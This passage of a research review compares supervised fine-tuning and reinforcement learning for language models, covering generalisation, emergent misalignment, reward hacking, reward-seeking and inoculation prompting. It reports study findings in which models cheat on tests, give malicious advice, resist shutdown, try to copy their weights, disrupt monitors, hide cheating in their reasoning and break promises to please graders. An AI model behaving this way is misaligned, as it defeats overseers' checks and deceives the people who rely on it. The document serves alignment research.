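In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied SFT and RL separately to the same starting model, using the same dataset and training all of the model's weights in each case. Their Qwen2.5 7B models ended up almost equally good at mathematics, scoring 69.2% on MATH-500 after SFT and 71.4% after RL. But on five tests of science and general knowledge, the starting model averaged 53.7%, compared with 40.8% after SFT and 55.6% after RL. About three quarters of SFT's loss came from CommonsenseQA, where the score dropped from 77.6% to 30.1%.

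To look for a cause inside the models, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and the crosscoder shows whether each is common to all the models or specific to one. Most features were common to the original and trained models. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

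Shi and colleagues then took questions that the RL model answered correctly but the original model didn't. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions across every task. Switching those features off made the RL model worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it better, even on new tasks.

This is good evidence that the features contribute to RL's improvement, but it doesn't show that only RL can strengthen them. Even with an identical dataset, RL trains on responses the model writes itself, and usually on more responses than supervised fine-tuning does. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that both differences matter.

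The same pattern appears in a very different task. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. The researchers first recorded what each model did, then used RL to reward answers that matched the record, with a bonus for the correct format.

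RL on one type of question often improved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to other types, though the gains were uneven. SFT on the same data did not carry over reliably. The model failed on questions unlike those in its training, and RL afterwards did not repair the damage. This could be another case of a model learning one form of answer and giving it whatever the question. RL on longer, multi-turn examples improved two models' answers to ordinary self-modelling questions but made Qwen3 8B's worse.

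There is evidence that RL also generalises better than SFT in models that handle images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes this to the training data and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

### Generalisation and variety after RLHF

All these RL runs used automatic rewards. The main comparison using rewards based on human preferences is older. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. One pair summarised Reddit posts, and the other followed general instructions. GPT-4 judged the results.

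RLHF scored higher than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but that doesn't necessarily mean it generalised better. When the summarisers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, both methods' scores fell by about the same amount. The same was true for instructions from a moderately different source. RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's only on the hardest test, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another.

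Some of the benefit came from the reward model alone. Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model, with n = 16, beat RLHF at summarisation, though not at following instructions. RLHF also had an advantage in data, because the SFT models had not used the human comparisons.

RLHF made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared their wording and meaning. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference.

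In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and quality, although it might be expected to preserve variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds a distinction between variety in a model's next-token predictions and variety in its finished responses, which SFT and reward-based training affect differently. An SFT experiment is therefore a poor guide to how varied a model's responses will be after RLHF.

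### What later training leaves in place

If later training barely changes a property that SFT has set, the results of an SFT experiment can apply directly to the final model. The strongest evidence that this happens in a commercial model comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The researchers ran SFT with Gemini's usual data on pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL.

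The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe responses to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. Judge models also checked responses to 50,000 real user prompts for a range of behaviours. De la Fuente and Conmy cite *Value Drifts*, a 2025 study by Bhatia and colleagues, as an earlier case in which SFT mattered more than later training.

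Google DeepMind limits its conclusion to current Gemini models. Many of the behaviours the judges flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which could make two models look more alike than they are. The result also covers only the RL that Gemini received, and the researchers did not specify its rewards. A different reward could still change these properties. If earlier RL-trained Gemini models wrote some of the SFT data, the properties may have originally come from RL.

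A property can be hard to remove even when it is known to come from SFT. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing undesirable examples from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

Other properties set by SFT are much less durable. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen3 32B model that other researchers had trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the model less likely to act out of self-interest in test scenarios. Further SFT on ordinary, harmless examples erased as much as 88% of that improvement. A version first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and de la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether the behaviour would survive RL.

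The order of training also affected forgetting. Training on another model's reasoning about the philosophy lowered the Qwen model's score on science questions. Adding ordinary examples with Qwen's own answers afterwards restored the score but weakened the new behaviour. Mixing those examples in from the start avoided most of the drop and kept the behaviour. Using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not restore the score.

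Gemini's SFT covers a broad mixture of data, whereas the Qwen model learned a narrow trait. That may be why Gemini's properties lasted and the Qwen model's trait didn't, although the later training also differed. A researcher who adds a behaviour with a small SFT dataset shouldn't assume it will last as Gemini's properties did.

### When each conclusion holds

SFT is most likely to generalise worse than RL when its data uses one set of instructions, leaves out the reasoning, or has only one response per problem. Many inexpensive SFT experiments use such data, so their failures to generalise are weak evidence about RL. Even when both methods use the same dataset, RL can keep an advantage because it trains on the model's own responses.

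SFT can generalise as well as RL when the instructions vary, the solutions contain good reasoning and cover many methods, and a capable model trains for long enough. The clearest examples relied on responses from models that had already been trained with RL. It is less certain that SFT can match RL without such responses, and none of these results shows that it would match RLHF with a learned reward model.

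The claim that RL generalises more widely than SFT is also a poor guide to which behaviours will spread. Yudelson and Ivanov found broad misalignment after SFT but not after RL. If the claim always held, bad behaviour learned through RL should have spread further.

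## Misalignment from narrow training under each method

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Researchers discovered it with SFT, and several groups have since looked for it under RL. Their results range from strong misalignment to none, which makes emergent misalignment a good test of how far SFT findings carry over to RL.

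### The original finding and its extension to bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that the training data didn't have to be code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question.

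SFT caused broad misalignment in every subject when the answers were wrong, but not when they were correct. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The test had 44 questions, and the judge model counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power was not enough. The results held across three seeds for each dataset.

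A language model wrote all these wrong answers, which may have strengthened the effect. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written text, they found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### The same effect under RL

Wang and colleagues ran their RL experiments on o3-mini, a reasoning model, using insecure code and three kinds of advice. A language model was instructed to score the responses. It rewarded inaccurate responses in some runs and accurate ones in others.

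Models rewarded for inaccurate responses became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues tested the latest version of each model that gave incoherent responses less than 5% of the time. Many of these were clearly misaligned, so the effect carried over from SFT to RL, at least in direction.

The RL result is more informative than another SFT result would be. The SFT examples came from a model that had been told to give wrong answers, and they might have conveyed a malicious attitude along with the errors. An RL reward is only a number, so it can't convey an attitude in that way. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

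Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after SFT on wrong answers, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They identified a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

o3-mini's written reasoning provides similar but less direct evidence. Before RL, the reasoning often mentioned the model's role as ChatGPT. After RL on inaccurate responses, it sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

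### Why safety training mattered only under RL

Wang and colleagues also trained "helpful-only" versions of both models, which had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Under SFT, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, but under RL, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart.

They hypothesise that the starting model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training. This fits the formula for the RLHF optimum, in which responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio.

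Suppose the grader in RLHF gives the same reward to careless wrong answers and malicious ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the safety-trained model's wrong answers is malicious before this training, and 1 in 50 of the helpful-only model's, each model will still have its original share at the optimum. Under SFT, the examples determine the share, and both models train on the same examples, so the earlier safety training makes little difference to the result.

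The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT results come from GPT-4o and the RL results from o3-mini. Even under SFT, safety training might have affected o3-mini differently from GPT-4o. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused requests in some areas, so the comparison may understate how much a lack of safety training matters under RL.

If the hypothesis is right, SFT on a safety-trained model will tend to overstate the misalignment that RL would cause in the same model. Finding no misalignment under RL would also be weak evidence about models with less safety training.

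### Cheating taught with harmless examples

AI companies are unlikely to reward insecure code or dangerous advice on purpose, but they sometimes accidentally reward cheating. During RL on coding tasks, for example, o3-mini learned to alter tests instead of fixing the bugs. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues therefore asked whether cheating alone could cause emergent misalignment, starting with SFT.

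The dataset contains 1,073 short conversations covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each one, the user asks for something such as a poem, an email or a simple function and explains how they will score it. The assistant then gives a poor response that scores well. A judge model removed conversations in which the assistant was dishonest or gave harmful advice.

GPT-4.1 learned to cheat well beyond these tasks. In a chess environment where rigging the game took several steps, it attempted to cheat 94% of the time. It also wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. It gave misaligned responses less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights to escape deletion. Taylor and colleagues found broad misalignment in only some of the four models they trained.

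Taylor and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the coding tasks alone, and no emergent misalignment appeared. The effect appeared only with a wider range of cheating, including over-optimised poetry. They take this as some evidence that RL on automatically checked code may not lead to broader misalignment. They add that developers also use human feedback to train models on tasks without a simple check.

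This qualification matters for RLHF because a reward model often scores emails, summaries and advice, and a policy can exploit its tendency to score long answers or lists higher. The full dataset is therefore closer in subject matter to RLHF than most of the later RL experiments, which used only coding tasks.

### Anthropic's experiment and an open reproduction

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether narrow training can cause broad misalignment under RL as well as SFT. They first told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is SFT on generated articles and similar texts. They then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned on every other evaluation,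 including tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Training on the documents alone had not raised their misalignment score, so the RL seemed to cause the misalignment.

Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. They used two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training.

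For the document version, Golechha and colleagues trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic texts describing three ways to make the tests report success regardless of what the program does. They then gave each model a short round of ordinary SFT, followed by RL on difficult programming problems. The reward came from the tests, with a smaller reward for using the right format. They trained every model with two seeds and no KL penalty. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

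These are the misalignment rates for the Olmo models after RL:

| Model and seed | Overall score | Betley and colleagues' questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

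The result depends heavily on which test is used. Frame Colleague accounts for 84% of the combined rates in the first row. Without it, the two smaller models would swap order, because seed 2 did worse on the other three tests. The overall scores are also lower than the average of the four columns. They match the sum divided by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's original set, although Golechha and colleagues dropped two of them as unsuitable for open models.

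The rates in the table are not all due to cheating. As a control, Golechha and colleagues trained models with the same RL in environments where the cheats did not work. The larger Olmo model ended up significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence was weaker for the smaller model because its control had also drifted towards misalignment.

Training on the documents significantly raised the overall misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b even before RL, but not those of the two smaller models. Anthropic had found no such increase. Some of the misalignment in the open models after RL may therefore have come from the earlier SFT.

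In another version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of these runs. The most misaligned ones had overall scores between 4.0% and 6.4%, while GPT-OSS 120b hardly changed.

The reproduction also includes a rare comparison of SFT and RL on the same model with the same tests. SFT on insecure code raised Olmo 32B's overall misalignment score by about 4 points. The three RL runs listed for this model in the document and prompt versions ended with scores between 5.7% and 6.4%. The RL figures are final scores rather than increases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that SFT causes much more misalignment than RL in this model. The striking results with GPT-4o may be due as much to the model as to the training method.

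### The KL penalty and hidden cheating

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so whether these results apply to it depends partly on how the penalty affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo models trained with a penalty often appeared to work on the problem honestly in their written reasoning, then submitted a cheat. Without the penalty, the models were more likely to mention the cheat in their reasoning, and the researchers saw more misalignment.

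One possible explanation is that the penalty discourages reasoning about cheating because such text is unusual. A model can keep most of its reasoning close to the original model's and depart from it only in the final program. If it never describes what it is doing as cheating, the behaviour may be less likely to affect how it acts elsewhere.

The evidence for this is thin. With one style of prompt, Olmo 32B's misalignment score was 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with β = 0.1. For Olmo 7B, however, the scores were 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02. Golechha and colleagues stress that they have not tested the effect on reasoning with enough seeds. A model that conceals its cheating may also conceal other misbehaviour, so a low score after training with a penalty could partly reflect undetected misbehaviour.

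### Frequent cheating without broader misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and did not tell their models how to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments that could be exploited in many ways. Some exploits depended on the particular problem, so the models could not simply memorise one trick. They used an automatic reward and no KL penalty.

Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS 120b sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also tried to cheat more in environments they had not seen during training. But there they often tried only the first exploit they came up with, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one.

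Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment. They looked for it with personality tests, conversations with the models and all six of Anthropic's evaluations. Scores on Anthropic's evaluations were close to zero. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the Monitor Disruption test, but it had also done so before RL.

They then tried to provoke the effect by adding instructions midway through training that described cheating as evil and forbade it completely. Disobeying such instructions, they reasoned, might teach the model to see itself as bad. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but the models did not become more misaligned. The models never mentioned the instructions in their reasoning.

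EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. During RL, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned to at all, unless the prompt asked them to.

### The behaviour matters as well as the method

It is tempting to conclude from Yudelson and Ivanov's two models that SFT causes emergent misalignment and RL doesn't. But their SFT taught insecure code and their RL taught cheating, and grouping all the experiments by behaviour gives a different picture:

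| Narrow behaviour | Result under SFT | Result under RL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or wrong advice | Broad misalignment in GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b; a small increase in Olmo 32B | Misalignment in o3-mini, and more in its helpful-only version |
| Cheating on coding tasks | None in GPT-4.1 | Strong in Anthropic's models, inconsistent in Olmo, almost none in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b |
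| Cheating on many kinds of task | Broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 | – |

Training on insecure code or wrong advice has effects in the same direction under SFT and RL. Training on cheating on code had no broader effect under SFT and mixed effects under RL, the opposite of what the simple conclusion would predict. Wang and colleagues also report that, in one case, models cheated on real coding tasks without becoming broadly misaligned, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

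A likely reason for the difference is that insecure code and dangerous advice harm the person who asked for help. Cheating on a programming test harms nobody directly, and a model can learn to do it without learning anything like malice. Harm to the user can't be the whole explanation, because Taylor and colleagues removed harmful examples from their dataset and still found misalignment. However, the dataset's poor poems and emails still let down a user, which a faked pass on an automatic test may not.

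The most useful missing experiment would be to run SFT on the original model with the cheating responses that GPT-OSS 120b produced during RL. If that caused broad misalignment, the training method would be responsible. If it didn't, the cheating behaviour itself would be the better explanation.

### Why the RL results disagree

Even among RL experiments on coding tasks, results range from strong misalignment at Anthropic to almost none in Yudelson and Ivanov's study. One difference is that Anthropic first trained its model on articles about reward hacking. Such articles might lead a model to treat many separate tricks as a single trait and associate that trait with bad intentions. RL would then strengthen the whole association.

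The relative strength of the results fits this account, because Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used documents and Yudelson and Ivanov didn't. But Anthropic and the institute also found some misalignment when they described the cheats only in the prompt. At most, then, the model needs to be told about cheating in some form before it learns to cheat.

In a further run, a configuration error led Golechha and colleagues to both train models on the documents and describe the cheats in the prompt. GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell significantly. So the lack of documents probably doesn't explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result with the same model.

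The starting model better explains the GPT-OSS 120b result. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b were both fully post-trained, whereas Golechha and colleagues' Olmo models had little or no post-training. If safety training protects a model more under RL than under SFT, as Wang and colleagues suspect, SFT should misalign the fully post-trained models and RL should affect them less, which is what Yudelson and Ivanov found. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the safety-trained o3-mini still became misaligned under RL when the grader rewarded bad advice.

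Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model's sense of identity also affects emergent misalignment. Many open models can't reliably give their own names. A model with a weak sense of self may learn bad behaviors without taking on a bad character, so training a stronger character first might make emergent misalignment more likely. This would help explain why Anthropic's models showed more of it than the open models did. Nobody has yet tested this idea by giving the same RL to one model with and without character training.

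Golechha and colleagues think that their three exploits were too easy to memorise, and that a greater variety might teach a general tendency to cheat, with broader consequences. But Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and found less misalignment, so they suggest that their models learned separate tricks. The number of exploits alone is therefore a poor predictor. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that variety of subject matters, since adding poems and emails made a difference. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments were nearly all software tasks.

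Their RL may also have been too weak. They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi K2.5, and they discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model began to produce random text in a small share of its responses. Longer training might have produced a more general change, but GPT-OSS 120b cheated reliably, and it is not obvious that a few hundred more steps of the same reward would make it malicious. Other researchers have mentioned unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment through RL that also failed, so the published results probably make the effect look more common than it is.

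Models also differ in how readily cheating spreads to new kinds of exploit. EleutherAI trained models with SFT on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked them to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. This second result from either model would not have predicted the other's, even though both were trained by the same method.

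### What RL strengthens

The policy gradient helps to explain why RL might teach a model to cheat without making it malicious. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour with probability p, the expected push from RL was p(1 − p). More generally, if responses with some trait earn Δ more reward on average than responses without it, the push on that trait is

p(1 − p)Δ

Suppose that a model looks for any way to pass the tests in 20% of its attempts, and that these attempts earn 0.5 more reward on average. RL's push toward this behavior is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08. If the model adopts a malicious persona in 1% of its attempts and this earns 0.1 more reward, the push toward the persona is only about 0.001. RL therefore strengthens the search for exploits about 80 times as much as the persona. The effect of SFT on responses that suggest a malicious persona doesn't depend on how often the model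 already adopts that persona or how much extra reward it earns.

This calculation treats each trait as a yes-or-no choice and covers only the training tasks, so it can't predict how much a habit will spread to other situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a fuller mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL.

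Models can earn reward in many environments by thinking about the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward hacker scores well by doing something its developers didn't intend. A reward-seeker works out what will score well and acts on it, even if the result is what the developers wanted. A model that decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably notice is a reward-seeker but not a reward hacker.

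The two kinds of good behaviour look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards task completion and a company whose leaders prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. A large difference between the copies' behaviour shows that the model is following the grader.

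Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
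|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during RL, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. Preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Training a model to reward-hack seems to make its behaviour depend more on what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120b models that other people had trained to reward-hack. Changing beliefs about the grader shifted these models' behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

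These results suggest that a model can score close to zero on tests of emergent misalignment and still have learned something dangerous during RL. The usual test questions are about ruling the world or the place of humans, and may offer no obvious grader to please. Yudelson and Ivanov's models likewise sought reward more after RL, but mainly when the scoring was easy to guess. A researcher who uses only the questions from the original SFT studies could miss the main effect of RL.

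RL does not always produce reward-seeking either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo runs differ in the model, the amount of RL and the environments, so the reason for the different results is unclear. *Physics of RL* proposes that the variety of training environments is important. In its simplified mathematical model, RL can favour reward-seeking even when the trait is very rare at first, provided the environments are diverse enough, because a habit that works in all of them then has an advantage over tricks that each work in one.

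Behaviour learned through RL may also last longer than the same behaviour learned through SFT. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and SFT could pass the exploits on to other models. In several cases, the exploits persisted more strongly in models that had learned them through RL than in those that had learned them through SFT. Researchers who study an SFT copy of a cheating model may therefore underestimate how hard the cheating is to remove from the original.

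### What to expect from RLHF

None of these experiments used a reward based on human preferences. Wang and colleagues' RL rewards came from a model grader instructed to favour wrong answers, and the cheating experiments used automatic tests. Applying the results to RLHF requires asking which traits a reward model would score highly.

People comparing two responses usually rate openly malicious ones lower, so Δ for a malicious persona should be negative. This is some reason to think ordinary RLHF would suppress the behaviour Betley and colleagues found. It would not apply if the reward model had itself learned to prefer harm, like the ones Puri and Prakash trained on harmful medical and financial advice. Training a policy against such a model would be much like training o3-mini with a grader that favoured wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the policy's safety training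 would then offer only partial protection.

By contrast, human raters may reward a model for telling people what they want to hear, even when they are trying to judge carefully. When they do, Δ is positive, and most models already show this behaviour often enough for RL to strengthen it from the start. For RLHF, an SFT experiment that teaches flattery or over-optimised emails is therefore likely to be a more realistic starting point than one that teaches insecure code, though its examples should come from responses the policy might give.

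## Remedies and detection methods first tested on supervised models

Researchers tend to try methods for preventing, removing or detecting a bad behaviour first on models trained with SFT, because SFT can produce the behaviour on demand. Inoculation prompting is the most useful test of whether such methods carry over, since it began as an SFT technique and several groups have since tried it under RL.

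### Inoculation prompting under SFT

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model does not show it without being asked. Suppose a dataset contains programs that cheat on their tests. The developer adds an instruction to cheat to every prompt, trains on the unchanged programs, and removes the instruction after training.

Two groups developed the method at about the same time and gave their papers the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it on four kinds of flawed data: programs that work only on the visible test, restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience goes with a high rating, mathematics help for users who are always right, and Reddit replies that are persuasive but toxic. In each case, suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of the skill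 the data was meant to teach. With two of the four instructions tried, a Qwen2 7B base model trained only on the flawed programs wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They also tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. The instruction greatly reduced the broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code without being asked.

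The instruction's wording strongly affects how well it works. In the mathematics task, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. They suggest choosing the instruction that produces the most unwanted behaviour before training. In four tests, the amount of unwanted behaviour an instruction produced before training correlated with its later success at between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, this method couldn't be used to choose between instructions because none of them made the untrained model cheat.

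### Why asking for a behaviour can stop it spreading

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. In the earlier example of a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts, one SFT example of cheating raises the logit for cheating by 0.999 times the learning rate. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.9, the same example raises the logit by only 0.1 times the learning rate. To make cheating 99% likely, training has to raise the logit by 11.5 without the instruction but only 2.4 with it.

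To test whether a model must understand an inoculation prompt for it to work, researchers taught a Qwen2.5 7B model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The model therefore has to know what an instruction means, and a difference between the training and test prompts is not enough.

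A less comforting explanation is that the model learns the behaviour fully but ties it to the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. They trained 120 models with SFT, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts on two base models. The further a system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction to be evil presumably moves a model far from its default.

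Both explanations could be partly right, but they make different predictions. If the model has changed less, the behaviour should stay rare whatever the prompt. If the model has tied the behaviour to the instruction, similar prompts should bring it back.

In SFT, the instruction changes only the prompts, but in RL it also changes the responses the model samples. If cheating earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected push toward cheating is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model cheats. An instruction that raises p from 0.001 to 0.9 increases this push about ninetyfold, from 0.001 to 0.09, whereas under SFT it would reduce the push tenfold. The model still needs to change less in total with the instruction, so inoculation could still work, but the model will learn to cheat much sooner. The instruction may create the problem it is meant to contain if the model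 would never have discovered the cheat without it.

### Inoculation prompting under RL

The most encouraging result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic, where cheating learned through RL led to broad misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. The RL reward in these experiments came from automatic checks on coding tasks.

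MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested the remedy with SFT, training a model on finished episodes whose prompts they had rewritten to say that hacking was acceptable. The model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent. The remedy worked under RL, but a researcher who had run only the SFT experiment would have rejected it.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) had similar success with an open model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt described the possible cheats. Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned. When the prompt also included a statement that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. The comparison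 used five RL runs per condition. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their RL experiments with other open models.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether inoculation reduces the cheating itself. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on programming problems, using an automatic grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. In the inoculated runs, the system prompt encouraged cheating. The researchers then tested the models with four other system prompts:

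| System prompt in the test | Cheating, ordinary RL | Cheating, inoculated RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy, ordinary RL | Accuracy, inoculated RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 45.4% | 39.1% |
| Default | 41.8% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | 37.3% | 43.3% | 39.6% |
| Cheating forbidden | 53.6% | 39.1% | 39.3% | 44.0% | 37.8% |

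Inoculation reduced cheating by 7 to 19 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Cheating rates with inoculation had standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, so some of the smaller reductions may be due to chance. Most of the improvement in accuracy also disappeared, whereas Wichers and colleagues had found that models inoculated during SFT kept most of what the data was meant to teach.

The loss of accuracy is to be expected if the instruction makes cheating common early in training. Once every response in a group cheats and earns full reward, that group provides no training signal for GRPO. SFT doesn't have this problem because its examples are fixed, so the model keeps learning whatever useful skills they contain.

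These RL results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic and Jose and Stastny measured whether cheating led to wider misalignment, while Zhao and colleagues measured how often the model cheated. Zhao and colleagues also tried only one inoculation instruction, as a baseline for their own method, and a different one might have worked better. Still, developers shouldn't assume that inoculation under RL will stop a model from cheating when it writes programs.

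Persona-preserving regularisation behaved differently under SFT and RL. It adds a KL penalty for changing the model's responses under the default prompt, while training on the task with a different prompt. Under SFT, it mostly confined cheating to the training prompt. Qwen3 4B cheated 74.2% of the time with that prompt and 10.7% with others, compared with about 69% in both cases without the penalty. Under RL, a similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% with every prompt, including the training prompt, and preserved most of the accuracy gain.

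Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, so RL had little cheating to reinforce. SFT examples teach the behaviour whether or not the model would try it on its own. The comparison isn't exact, because the SFT penalty was an average over the original model's responses, while the RL penalty was an average over the responses of the model being trained. But researchers who tested this remedy only with SFT would have greatly underestimated it.

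### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, using eight seeds. In ordinary tests, the instruction reduced misalignment, as Tan and colleagues had found. But harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought the misalignment back. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

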